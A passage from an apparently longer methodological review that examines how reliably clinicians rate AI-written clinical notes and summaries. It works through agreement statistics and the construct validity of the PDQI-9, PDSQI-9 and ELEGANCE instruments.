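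Testing rival scribes on the same consultations with the same rule removes many of these differences, but the choice of rule can still affect the result. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidate errors upheld was about 4.5 times as high for the worst of the three scribes as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the worst scribe's share was only 1.2 times the best's, and the second and third scribes swapped ranks.

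## How far do clinicians agree when they rate the same text?

Attribute scores depend on which clinician gives them. Published figures for agreement range from slightly below zero to 0.95. Part of that range comes from the clinicians and their working conditions. Much of the rest arises because some figures describe a single rater's scores and others describe the average of scores from as many as 31 raters.

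### Two studies of the PDQI-9

In the 2012 validation study, *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, seven directors or assistant directors of training programmes and 24 attending physicians and chief residents rated nine hospital notes. The ICC was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.91), and internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was between 0.87 and 0.94. PDQI-9 scores also separated the notes that physicians had rated best and worst on a single general-impression question. Within individual notes, though, the correlation between the total score and the general impression ranged from −0.68 to 0.86, which is odd for two measures of the same quality.

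A 2017 study at a private emergency department in Melbourne, which compared notes typed by trained human scribes with notes doctors typed themselves, found almost no agreement between raters. An emergency physician and a second rater, either a senior resident or a senior nurse, scored each of 217 notes on the PDQI-9. The correlation between the two totals was 0.07, and one note received 18 out of 45 from one rater and 41 from the other. The researchers then picked four notes to represent good and poor quality, and all nine raters scored them, but the totals did not distinguish between the notes. Fox and colleagues cite the study as evidence that PDQI-9 scores depend on the rater and not on the note.

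Cronbach's alpha in Melbourne was nevertheless 0.93, as high as in the 2012 study. If a generous rater gives every note 5 on all nine attributes and a strict rater gives every note 3 on all nine, the attribute scores vary together perfectly and alpha is 1, but only because the raters differ. A high alpha is therefore not evidence that two raters would agree about a note.

The Melbourne raters also answered two yes/no questions. They agreed 55% of the time on whether the note had an error or omission. About 43% of their answers to this question were yes, and two people answering yes at random at that rate would agree 51% of the time (0.43² + 0.57²). They agreed 88% of the time on whether they could manage the patient from the note alone, but about 92% of those answers were yes, so chance would produce 85% agreement.

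Several differences between the studies help explain how the same instrument produced both results. The Melbourne raters had no training and no agreed standards. They saw a single consultation and spent two to four minutes on each note, whereas the raters in the 2012 study could read the patient's whole history and took seven to ten minutes. One Melbourne rater gave every note a 4 for accuracy because they thought it was impossible to judge without having been at the consultation. Nurses may also need different information from a note than physicians do.

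Nine people rated the notes, and some were much stricter than others. If the same two people had scored every note, a constant gap between their scores would not have lowered the correlation. When the pairs change from note to note, the gap changes too, which can hide real differences between the notes.

### One rater or an average of several

The two studies may also differ in how many raters stand behind each figure. A mark varies partly because texts differ in quality, and partly for reasons to do with the rater, such as attention or personal taste. Call the variance from the texts T and the remaining variance E. For one rater, the ICC is T / (T + E). When k raters score each text and an analyst averages their marks, T stays the same and E shrinks to E / k, because the raters' individual errors partly cancel. The reliability of the average is therefore T / (T + E / k). If r is the ICC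 for one rater, this equals

reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the Melbourne figure of 0.07 is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of 24 such raters a reliability of 24 × 0.07 / (1 + 23 × 0.07) = 0.64. The average of a large enough group can therefore have a fairly high reliability even when its members barely agree.

The formula can also be rearranged to give one rater's reliability as R / (k − (k − 1) × R), where R is the reliability of an average of k raters. If the 0.83 in the 2012 study describes an average of the seven directors, one director's reliability is 0.83 / (7 − 6 × 0.83) = 0.41. If it describes an average of the 24 other physicians, one physician's reliability is 0.17, close to the Melbourne result.

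### Agreement in the PDSQI-9 study

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* reports the largest test of agreement on model-written summaries. The test used the records of 200 patients at UW Health, each with three to five notes from earlier visits. GPT-4o summarised 100 of the records, and two smaller open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3-8B, summarised 50 each. To get a wide range of quality, the researchers gave GPT-4o a random mixture of good and bad instructions and gave the smaller models only bad ones. The bad instructions encouraged errors such as hallucinations and omissions.

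Five junior physicians and two senior ones produced 779 ratings. They first attended a live training session, practised, and scored three further example cases. Junior physicians took about 11 minutes per rating, including reading the notes. On the 48 summaries used to compare the two groups, their scores did not differ significantly. That is weak evidence of agreement, because two groups can have the same typical score while disagreeing about individual summaries.

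The overall ICC was 0.867, which the paper calls strong, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.575, which it calls moderate. The two values differ almost entirely because they describe different numbers of raters. The ICC is an ICC(3,k), which measures the reliability of the average of k raters, here five. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867) = 0.57 for one rater, nearly the same as Krippendorff's alpha, which already describes individual marks.

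The table applies the same calculation to each attribute scored from 1 to 5. The last column shows how many raters would have to score each summary for the reliability of their average score to reach 0.8, a common target.

| Attribute | ICC, average of five | ICC, one rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cited | 0.947 | 0.78 | 0.765 | 2 |
| succinct | 0.911 | 0.67 | 0.663 | 2 |
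| thorough | 0.793 | 0.43 | 0.421 | 6 |
| organized | 0.792 | 0.43 | 0.400 | 6 |
| accurate | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 | 6 |
| useful | 0.751 | 0.38 | 0.348 | 7 |
| synthesized | 0.611 | 0.24 | 0.308 | 13 |
| comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.146 | 20 |
| overall | 0.867 | 0.57 | 0.575 | 4 |

Physicians agreed most on whether a summary had citations and whether it was short, which they could judge without much clinical knowledge. Accuracy and thoroughness matter more for safety, but differences between summaries explained less than half of the variance in one physician's scores on those attributes. A hospital that has one physician score each summary should expect a reliability of 0.43 at best for accuracy, even with the same instrument, training and mix of summaries. Raising that to 0.8 would take six physicians, who at 11 minutes each would spend more than an hour on every summary.

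For the yes/no item "stigmatizing", the paper reports only how often the raters were unanimous, which was in 61% of cases for the original notes and 87% for the summaries. Both figures are hard to interpret because stigmatizing language is uncommon. If five raters ignored the text and each answered yes at random 3% of the time, they would all answer no in 0.97⁵ = 86% of cases.

### Strict raters and Cronbach's alpha

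ICC(3,k) measures consistency, meaning whether raters put the texts in the same order with the same gaps between them. It ignores differences in strictness. Suppose that two raters score three summaries:

| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater B | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Rater B always scores two points lower than rater A, so the consistency ICC is a perfect 1, although the raters never give the same mark. If a summary needs a 4 to pass, rater A passes two summaries and rater B passes none.

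Differences in strictness do lower Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For numerical scales, disagreement is the average squared difference between marks. Here the two marks for the same summary always differ by 2, so the observed disagreement is 4. The expected disagreement, averaged over every possible pair of the six marks, whichever summary they belong to, is also 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4 / 4 = 0, compared with an ICC of 1.

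For most attributes in the PDSQI-9 study, alpha is only slightly below the ICC for one rater. This suggests that the physicians were about equally strict, unlike the Melbourne raters, and disagreed mainly about which summaries were good.

The paper also gives a Cronbach's alpha for each attribute, and for seven of the eight it equals the ICC to three decimal places. For accurate, both are 0.791. This looks like a second piece of evidence, but it is the same quantity under another name. Cronbach's alpha can be calculated from any table of marks with texts in one direction and several columns of marks in the other:

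alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the columns / variance of the row totals)

Alpha measures internal consistency when the columns are attributes, but when they are raters, as they are here, it is mathematically identical to ICC(3,k). In the example above, each rater's marks have a variance of 1 and the totals (8, 6 and 4) have a variance of 4, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 2 / 4) = 1, the same as the ICC. In the paper, the two values differ only for the "synthesized" attribute (0.611 and 0.666). Raters scored it only when they thought it applied, so the two calculations probably handled the missing marks differently.

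The duplication reveals a problem with the paper's confidence intervals. The accuracy ICC and alpha have the same value, but the interval is 0.790 to 0.793 for the ICC and 0.724 to 0.845 for alpha. Only the wider interval is believable for a study of 200 summaries. The interval for the overall ICC, 0.867 to 0.868, is also far too narrow.

### When all the texts are good

Reliability depends on the texts as well as on the raters. In the formula T / (T + E), texts of similar quality have a small T, so the ICC is lower even if the raters are equally careful. In the PDSQI-9 study's overall figure for one rater, T is 0.566 and E is 0.434. If T were halved, the ICC would be 0.283 / (0.283 + 0.434) = 0.39, and the ICC for the average of five raters would fall from 0.87 to 0.77. For accuracy, one rater's reliability would drop from 0.43 to 0.27, and reaching 0.8 would take 11 raters instead of six.

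A hospital testing current products is likely to face this problem because its summaries will vary much less in quality than those used to develop the PDSQI-9, half of which were made deliberately bad. The variation will shrink further as models improve. Even in the development study, most summaries scored 4 or 5 for accurate and comprehensible, and none scored 1 for comprehensible. The paper acknowledges that these lopsided scores affected its reliability figures.

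In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (2026), two groups of evaluators scored 55 notes on a modified PDQI-9. Their scores were within one point of each other for 96% to 100% of notes, depending on the attribute, but the ICCs ranged from −0.07 to 0.35. The lowest ICC was for "comprehensible", even though the two groups gave the same score to 78% of notes on that attribute.

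For example, suppose two raters score 20 notes. Each gives 18 notes a 5 and two notes a 4, but they pick different notes for the 4s. They agree exactly on 16 of the 20 notes (80%) and are never more than one point apart, yet the correlation between their scores is −0.11. With so few low scores, the correlation depends entirely on whether the raters gave them to the same notes.

The low ICCs in the Arabic-English study mean that the scores can't be used to rank those notes. The evaluators weren't necessarily careless, since the notes may well have been uniformly good. But the high percentages of agreement don't show that the evaluators would have noticed a bad note. A team could test this by mixing in notes with known errors. Doing so would probably raise the ICC, but the higher value wouldn't show how well raters can tell good notes apart.

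*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026) found a similar gap. Seven residents rated summaries of 31 calls about patients with heart attacks, with two residents rating each summary. The two gave the same mark in 62% of cases, but the average weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when ratings are close, was 0.19. Kappas for individual pairs ranged from −0.23 to 1, which is unsurprising given that each resident rated only eight or nine summaries.

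### An index that depends on an assumption

The index r_WG avoids the problem of similar texts because it measures only how much raters' marks for a single text vary. It is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of those marks to the variance expected from random marking. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes* to test the AI scribe made by Suki, which employed four of the five authors. For 97 visits in five specialties, they compared the scribe's note with one that a specialist wrote from the same recording. Two evaluators from the specialty scored both notes on a modified PDQI-9 without knowing which was which.

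Palm and colleagues treat values above 0.7 as high agreement. Every attribute exceeded 0.7 in general medicine, orthopaedics, and obstetrics and gynaecology. Average agreement was lower in paediatrics (0.76) and cardiology (0.68), where agreement on the attribute "organized" was only 0.48.

These r_WG values depend on how random marking is defined. The usual assumption is that a random rater picks each of the five points equally often, which gives a variance of (5² − 1) / 12 = 2. If two evaluators give a note 4 and 5, the variance of their marks is 0.5, so r_WG is 1 − 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, which is considered high. But clinicians rarely give real notes a 1 or a 2, and the average marks in this study lay between 3.7 and 4.8. If a random rater instead gives a 4 half the time, and a 3 and a 5 a quarter of the time each, the random variance is also 0.5, and r_WG for the same two marks is 1 − 0.5 /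 0.5 = 0.

Two raters who marked in this way without reading the notes would therefore average 0.75 under the usual assumption, so a value above 0.7 is weak evidence that evaluators were responding to the notes. Palm and colleagues describe their benchmark only as "expected random variance".

The choice of benchmark matters even more for hallucination, a yes/no item with an average r_WG of 0.94. If the benchmark is the variance of a random choice between two answers, 0.94 means that the evaluators disagreed on about 3% of notes. If the analysts used the five-point benchmark of 2 here too, the evaluators disagreed on about 24%. The evaluators reported hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. Two people who each flagged a quarter of notes at random would disagree on 37.5%, yet would score 0.91 under the five-point benchmark.

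Suki has since taken a much less favourable view of the PDQI-9. Its *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* reports a test of the instrument on 84 paired notes in four specialties. Raters could not agree on what counts as a hallucination, even ratings of accuracy were unreliable, and a data-formatting bug had at first hidden the worst disagreement. The page also notes that the 2012 validation used nine notes from only three charts. It promotes Suki's own white paper on the subject, but the company has little reason to exaggerate the flaws of a method it had used to support its product.

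Palm and colleagues found one strict rater, a cardiologist whose scores were consistently lower than the other evaluator's. They argue that this does not harm the comparison between the two kinds of note, which is true as long as the strict rater marks both kinds down equally, because the difference between the averages stays the same. Strictness does distort comparisons between specialties, and it would distort the results of applying any pass mark. The evaluators' overall preferences were more consistent than their marks. In each of the five specialties, both evaluators more often preferred the same kind of note, although one paediatric evaluator was almost evenly split.

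### Thirty-one clinicians and thirty summaries

*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), a study led from Ghent University Hospital, reports one of the highest agreement figures for clinical summaries and also some of the lowest. In the study, 31 clinicians evaluated GPT-4o summaries of 30 Dutch-language discharge letters, which a physician had adapted from real ones to protect patients' identities. About half of the clinicians were hospital specialists, and most of the rest were general practitioners. For each summary, they answered 61 yes/no questions about layout and 33 about content, and gave a global score from 1 to 4.

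| Measure | Questions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ICC | layout and content | 0.945 |
| ICC | content | 0.908 |
| ICC | global score | 0.776 |
| Median Cohen's kappa between pairs | layout and content | 0.36 |
| Fleiss' kappa | content | 0.22 |

Cohen's kappa is the equivalent of Fleiss' kappa for two raters. Deschepper attributes the gap between the ICCs and the kappas partly to prevalence, because lopsided answers lower kappa and raise the ICC. For example, clinicians answered yes to 88% of layout questions.

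Averaging explains the gap between the ICCs and the kappas better than lopsided answers do. Deschepper does not state which form of the ICC the study used, but the figures fit an ICC for the average rating of all 31 clinicians. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an ICC of 0.945 for 31 raters gives 0.945 / (31 − 30 × 0.945) = 0.36 for one rater, the same as the median Cohen's kappa. For content, 0.908 becomes 0.24, which matches the Fleiss' kappa of 0.24 for whether an item was correct. The layout results also count against the idea that lopsided answers raise the ICC, because the questions about the conclusion section had the most lopsided answers of all and the lowest ICC for layout (0.65).

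If the global score's ICC is also for 31 raters, one clinician's global score has a reliability of 0.10, which is close to the Melbourne result. Reaching 0.8 would require averaging the scores of 36 clinicians. Clinicians who found more of the content correct gave higher global scores, as they should, but they disagreed about what was correct and how much it mattered.

Much of the disagreement about content concerned medication. On the typical medication question, 69% of clinicians were on the same side, compared with 84% for content overall. This was partly because clinicians interpreted instructions in GPT-4o's prompt, such as "show temporary medication", differently. In one letter, vitamin D appeared on the list at admission but not at discharge. GPT-4o described it as unchanged, which some clinicians counted as a hallucination and others did not. Better training would not have settled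 this, because the clinicians lacked a rule for what the summary should contain when the letter is unclear.

### Agreement about errors

Clinicians can also disagree about errors, even though they can compare each statement with its source. Fox and colleagues cite a preregistered, blinded study by Bergman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was low (Gwet's AC1 = 0.24).

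AC1 corrects for chance, as kappa does, but it assumes that chance agreement falls as the split between yes and no answers becomes more uneven. It therefore avoids the very low values that kappa can produce when nearly every answer is yes, so prevalence is unlikely to explain the low agreement here. If about half of the answers were yes, chance agreement would be 50%, and an AC1 of 0.24 would mean that two clinicians agreed on 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 62% of the flagged errors.

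This weakens the clinical checks on the census of three AI scribes. The two clinicians accepted almost every error they reviewed, but they reviewed different items, so the team could not measure their agreement. The study by Bergman and colleagues suggests that other clinicians could have rejected many of those errors. If experts are this divided, CREOLA's error rates would also have been different if another senior clinician had settled the disputes.

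### Training raters

In training, raters usually score a few texts separately, compare scores, discuss the differences and write down what they decide. In *Does the Medium Matter?*, a study of medical students' reflective writing, for example, five faculty members read the rubric's description, scored two essays and met to discuss them, then asked the rubric's original authors to clarify some definitions. They scored two more batches of ten essays, discussing each batch and updating a shared document of scoring decisions. Training ended when the ICC for the overall score reached 0.80.

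*Development of a checklist for evaluating psychiatric reports* compared trainees' scores with those of two doctors who had helped develop the checklist. The doctors scored five reports in advance. Seven trainees, most of them interns, then scored the same reports, and the researchers regarded 80% agreement with the doctors' answers as acceptable.

Raters who train only on each other's marks can learn to share a mistake, such as accepting a note that records an examination the transcript never mentions. Training them to match an expert's answers prevents this if the expert is right, but otherwise teaches them the expert's mistakes. For accuracy and omissions, the best training material is a set of notes with deliberately planted errors, because then nobody has to decide whether the errors are real.

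Ending training as soon as the ICC reaches a target also tends to overstate agreement, because one batch can reach the target by chance. A team should measure agreement again on new texts, ideally the ones it wants to evaluate. The PDSQI-9's raters established agreement on three example cases before the main study, but three cases are too few for a dependable estimate. On the real summaries, the reliability of a single rater's accuracy scores was still only 0.43. Training probably helped make the raters equally strict, but without an untrained comparison group, nobody can tell how much.

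### Generalisability studies

An ICC groups all variance not due to the texts into one or two error terms. In a generalisability study, several raters score several texts under planned conditions, and researchers estimate how much variance comes from each source, such as the text, the rater's strictness, the specialty or the day. The researchers can then calculate how reliable other rating designs would be.

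Suppose that such a study finds a variance of 0.4 between texts, 0.3 from strictness and 0.3 from everything else.

| Purpose of the scores | Variance that counts as error | One rater | Six raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank texts that the same raters scored | everything else | 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 | 0.4 / 0.45 = 0.89 |
| Apply a pass mark | strictness and everything else | 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.40 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80 |

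The first row is the consistency ICC. A hospital with a pass mark needs the second.

The calculation changes again when the hospital wants to compare two scribes rather than score each note dependably. Differences between one scribe's notes then become a source of error too, since a different sample of visits would give a different average. Suppose the hospital can collect 600 ratings per scribe, and that the variance between a scribe's notes is 0.57 and the variance from other errors is 0.43. If six raters score each of 100 notes, the variance of the average is 0.57 / 100 + 0.43 / 600 = 0.0064. If one rater scores each of 600 notes, it is 1 / 600 = 0.0017, so the standard error is about half as large. One rater per note is too unreliable for judging that note but is better for comparing the scribes, provided each rater scores the same number of notes from both.

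This advantage disappears if raters are strict about one scribe and lenient about the other, for example because they dislike the first one's style. Suki reported a similar problem, in which the same raters behaved differently depending on which model had written the note. Scoring more notes does not remove this kind of error, which only more raters can average out. Measuring it requires every rater to score notes from every scribe. Having raters rescore some notes weeks later would also show how far they agree with themselves, which the PDSQI-9 study did not test.

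## Do the scores measure the quality they name?

Agreement between physicians is evidence for only one of Messick's six aspects of construct validity. Unlike most papers on clinical rating instruments, *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* also reports a factor analysis, a comparison of good summaries with bad ones, and a test against the length of the source notes. The developers print their rubric, their prompts and some raw statistical output, so readers can check the work. They conclude that the instrument, the PDSQI-9, has robust construct validity and is ready for use in clinical practice. The data support a narrower claim, that trained physicians can use it to tell very poor summaries from good ones.

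### Four factors from eight attributes

Eight attributes may measure eight different qualities or all measure the same one. Factor analysis looks for a few unseen qualities, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between the attributes. An attribute's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two, if the factors are uncorrelated with one another. If "organized" has a loading of 0.8 on a factor and "comprehensible" has 0.7, and neither depends on any other factor, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the attribute's variance that the factor explains, which is 64% for "organized" here.

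In an exploratory analysis, the software finds the loadings that fit best and the analyst decides how many factors to keep. In a confirmatory analysis, the analyst first specifies the number of factors and which attributes belong to each, then checks whether the data are consistent with that structure.

The PDSQI-9's developers report four factors: organization, clarity, accuracy and utility. Together these explain 58% of the variance in the eight attributes with five-point scales, which the developers take as support for the instrument's structure. However, three of the factors rest on a single attribute each, so each is just that attribute renamed. The attribute "synthesized" belongs to none of the four. Its loading of −0.347 on one factor means that factor explains about 12% of its variance. The appendix gives the factors' shares as 39%, 22%, 21% and 18%, but these are shares of the explained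 variance. They equal 23%, 13%, 12% and 10% of the total variance.

The paper calls the analysis confirmatory, although the developers chose the number of factors from the same data and the appendix shows an exploratory analysis of a sample of 118. A good fit was almost guaranteed with four factors, because the model uses 26 free parameters to reproduce 28 correlations. Eight attributes have 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 correlations, and a four-factor exploratory model has 8 × 4 = 32 loadings, less 6 that depend only on how the analyst orients the factors.

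A common rule of thumb keeps only factors with an eigenvalue above 1, which account for more variance than a single attribute does. The first three eigenvalues are 2.648, 1.156 and 0.986, so the rule would keep two factors rather than four. The rule is crude and the third factor narrowly misses the cutoff, but these figures give no specific reason to keep four.

The summaries may also have shaped the result. The researchers mixed good and bad instructions at random, so a summary could lack citations and still be well organised. Attributes varied separately in this way tend to form separate factors. The scores might group differently in a hospital where one product writes every summary with the same prompt.

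### What the factors imply for a total

If the four factors are real, they are a reason not to combine the eight attributes into a single total. The largest eigenvalue is 2.648, so a total can explain at most 2.648 / 8 = 33% of the variance in the attributes' standardised scores, whatever weights a hospital uses.

The same eigenvalue limits Cronbach's alpha across the attributes to at most 8/7 × (1 − 1/2.648) = 0.71. The paper reports an overall alpha of 0.879 as evidence of internal consistency, but that value, like the alphas for the separate attributes, measures how consistent the raters were with one another. A lower alpha across attributes is not a defect in itself, since a summary with good citations need not have clear prose, but it does mean that two summaries with the same total can have quite different faults.

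A total score can hide differences in quality. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital scored 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written them. Both kinds had a median total of 14 out of 15. The model's summaries were less complete (a median of 4.5 against 5) but more concise (5 against 4.5), and these differences cancelled out in the total. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the model's.

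### Good summaries against deliberately bad ones

A known-groups comparison tests whether an instrument separates texts already known to differ in quality. In the PDSQI-9 study, high-quality summaries scored higher than low-quality ones (p < 0.001). An instrument must pass this test to be useful, and the PDQI-9 failed a small version of it in Melbourne.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because the researchers made the difference between the groups very large. The poor summaries came from weaker models whose prompts contained "anti-rules" aimed at the instrument's own attributes. The test therefore shows that physicians notice the faults that the PDSQI-9 covers. It can't show whether an attribute is missing, because the researchers planted no faults outside the list, such as contradictory statements about a penicillin allergy.

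Weaker models with bad instructions probably also write worse prose. A physician who never opened the source notes and scored only the style of each summary might separate the two groups just as well, so the comparison can't show whether the accuracy scores measure accuracy.

A small p-value doesn't mean that the groups are far apart. If the average scores of 100 good summaries and 100 bad ones differ by half a standard deviation, the p-value is about 0.0005, yet a randomly chosen good summary outscores a randomly chosen bad one only 64% of the time. A hospital needs to know that percentage for summaries as similar as those of two competing products. Telling good texts apart is much harder than telling good from bad. When Shah and colleagues ranked ten notes from a late version of one scribe, two clinicians' rubrics placed the same note about two positions apart on average.

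A more informative comparison would introduce one fault into each of several good summaries, for example by deleting the mention of swollen lips from a summary of the woman with the cough. The score for thorough should fall, while the scores for organized and comprehensible should stay the same. If all three fell, the attributes would not be measuring separate qualities.

### Discriminant validity

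The paper presents its known-groups comparison as evidence of discriminant validity, but in measurement theory that term usually refers to evidence that a measure is distinct from measures of other qualities. Campbell and Fiske (1959) used it this way in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* and pointed out that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with a test from which it was supposed to differ. Scores for accuracy and succinctness could both separate good summaries from bad ones even if both reflected a single general impression.

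Campbell and Fiske's method requires measuring at least two qualities in at least two ways each. One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings therefore mostly reflected the method of measurement.

Raters can serve as the measurement methods in a test of validity, in which case two physicians' scores for accuracy should correlate more strongly than one physician's scores for accuracy and succinctness.

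The PDSQI-9's published figures allow a rough version of this test, and the instrument does fairly well. The reliability of one physician's score, which is close to the average correlation between two physicians, ranges from 0.17 to 0.78 across the eight attributes, with a mean of 0.44. The largest eigenvalue is 2.648, so the average correlation between different attributes is at most (2.648 − 1) / 7 = 0.24. Scores for the same attribute therefore seem to correlate more strongly, on average, than scores for different attributes, which is better evidence of discriminant validity than the comparison the paper offers under that name.

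The attributes "comprehensible" (0.17) and "synthesized" (0.24) do not exceed the limit. The comparison is also rough because the factor analysis may have used scores averaged over several physicians, which would hide impressions peculiar to one of them.

### Ratings against measured defects

Messick's external aspect also calls for comparing scores with an independent count of errors. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), which builds automated checks from clinicians' complaints about AI scribes, made this comparison for visit notes. Clinicians' ratings from 1 to 5 were only weakly related to the defects it measured. The top-rated notes still omitted about 21% of the facts of the case, so a top rating did not guarantee a complete note. However, some of those facts may not have mattered to the next clinician, and automated checks also make mistakes.

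The study also assesses which of five common complaints the PDQI-9 and PDSQI-9 could capture. It finds that they partly cover an invented normal examination, through accuracy, and a dose missing from the note, through completeness. It finds that they do not cover the other three: a treatment recommendation in the history section, an active problem described as "history of", and a patient's sex that differs from the chart. The researchers based these conclusions on their own reading of the instruments, without raters, and the conclusion about the last complaint seems too harsh. A physician who compared the text with the chart could mark the wrong sex as a falsification under the PDSQI-9. The misplaced recommendation is a better example of a gap, because it may be entirely accurate.

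### How raters arrive at a score

The PDSQI-9's developers rely on correlations with the length of the source notes as evidence for Messick's substantive aspect of validity, which concerns the process behind a score. Summaries of longer notes tended to score lower on thorough (−0.31), succinct (−0.20) and organized (−0.19). The correlation with thorough was the strongest, which fits the theory that long records are harder to summarise, because a longer record contains more that a summary could omit.

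These relationships are weak. Note length accounts for about 4% of the variance in the scores for succinct and organized, and 10% for thorough. In a sample of 118, the correlations for succinct and organized have p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04. If the eight attributes were unrelated to length and independent of each other, there would still be about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) that at least one correlation had a p-value below 0.05. The correlation for thorough is much harder to attribute to chance.

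Physicians would also produce this pattern if they grew tired and irritable over long records, or took points off any summary that looked long.

Messick thought direct study of the process might be the most illuminating evidence, and suggested asking people to think aloud as they work. *Evaluating factors that impact scoring an open response situational judgment test* shows why direct study is useful in addition to correlations. The test asks people to write how they would handle a difficult situation. The researchers first found no strong correlation between the scores and features of the answers that should not matter, such as language. They then watched assessors score anyway, because assessors might still have noticed those features and used them.

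Studies of clinical examinations provide a model for investigating how raters reach their scores. Hyde, Fessey and colleagues (2022), in *OSCE rater cognition*, interviewed 31 examiners in three countries, who thought aloud as they rated students on video. *Pre-clerkship EPA assessments* describes a similar protocol in detail. The assessors practised on a separate video. The researchers gave them no theory to fit their thoughts into, paused the recording whenever an assessor made a judgement, and asked for the assessor's thoughts if more than four minutes passed without one.

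The same protocol would work for a rater who has the cough note and its transcript. If one rater says "I can't find this chest examination in the conversation" and another says "this reads like a proper note", only the first is scoring accuracy, even if both give the note a 2. Correlations would not have revealed why one of the Melbourne raters gave every note a 4 for accuracy.

Raters who think aloud may check the source more carefully than usual because they know someone is listening. *Thinking-aloud methodology applied to health questionnaire development and validation* (2026) explains that the method's originators wanted people to report their thoughts without explaining them, because explaining can change the sequence of thought. The results also need interpretation. *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability* contrasts the view that assessors differ because they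 need more training with the view that their differences are meaningful. A rater who never opens the transcript needs training, but a nurse who marks a summary down for an omission that doesn't matter to physicians may have a good reason.

### Consequences

The paper has no evidence about what happens when people act on PDSQI-9 scores. This is partly because an instrument's effects can't be studied until people use it. Messick also accepted that a validator may have to do without one kind of evidence if the rest is convincing.

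But he counted potential consequences as well as actual ones, because people who anticipate them know where to look for side effects. For example, adding links to the source notes can raise a product's average score by half a point, so if hospitals choose products by their average score, vendors will add links before they fix omissions. The links would be useful, but the half point would look like better summarising. The study was not designed to test whether high scores go with safer care for patients.

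Researchers have also begun to use the physicians' scores as a standard for automated raters. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tests how closely language models can reproduce human PDSQI-9 scores, using 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing. These 200 summaries appear to be the ones used in the validation study. If so, the results add no independent evidence for the instrument. A model that learns to match the physicians will also learn any mistakes they share.

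### ELEGANCE

There is similar evidence for ELEGANCE, a seven-item questionnaire for radiologists published later the same year. *Development and Validation of a Questionnaire to Evaluate AI-Generated Summaries for Radiologists* (Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. Five items come from QUEST, the framework by Tam and colleagues, and the Moscow team added structure and correctness of language. Radiologists rated 132 summaries of 44 patient records, written to help a colleague prepare a report on an abdominal CT scan. Six items have five-point scales with every point described, and the seventh, falsification, is a yes/no question.

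The confirmatory factor analysis supported two factors, one for content and one for form.

| Factor | Item | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Content | satisfaction | 0.97 |
| Content | applicability | 0.96 |
| Content | relevance | 0.95 |
| Content | completeness | 0.86 |
| Content | falsification | 0.45 |
| Form | structure | 0.90 |
| Form | language and terminology | 0.79 |

Vasilev and colleagues compared this two-factor model with a one-factor model on four indices of how closely each reproduces the data. The two-factor model met all four of the paper's thresholds, but it only narrowly met the one for the root mean square error of approximation, scoring 0.079 against a limit of 0.08. The one-factor model exceeded that limit, scoring 0.116, but met the other three thresholds. The two-factor model therefore fits the data better, but one general factor fits them nearly as well.

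The loadings also imply that the scores for applicability and satisfaction correlate at about 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.93, so radiologists were rating nearly the same thing on both.

Falsification, the item that matters most for safety, is the exception. The content factor explains only about 20% of its variance (0.45²). Vasilev and colleagues suggest this may be because the item is yes/no and because ordinary errors are hard to tell from hallucinations, and they rightly kept it. But total scores in the validation ran from 6 to 30, the exact range of six five-point items, so falsification seems not to count towards the total, and a well-written summary with an invented tumour could score 30.

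The wording of the completeness item also doesn't match its name. The paper defines completeness as the inclusion of all necessary information, but raters are asked whether the summary provides relevant information beyond what the prompt requested. A radiologist who notices that the summary omits the patient's main complaint would have to record this under relevance, where the descriptions of the lower scores include missing key aspects.

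The known-groups comparison was more controlled than the PDSQI-9's. A physician used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to write three versions of each record's summary. The good version was faithful and well structured. The moderate one left out some details and added redundant ones. The poor one left out critical information, contained factual errors and had no clear structure. Another doctor then checked every version against the record. Total scores differed significantly between all three groups (p < 0.001 for each pair), so the instrument can detect moderate as well as severe losses of quality.

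However, the poor versions were very poor in every respect, so radiologists had no chance to show that they could mark down one quality and leave the others alone. In the published example, a 75-year-old man needs an urgent scan for severe abdominal pain, and his record mentions earlier lung cancer. The poor summary leaves out the cancer and gives his only complaint as two days without a bowel movement.

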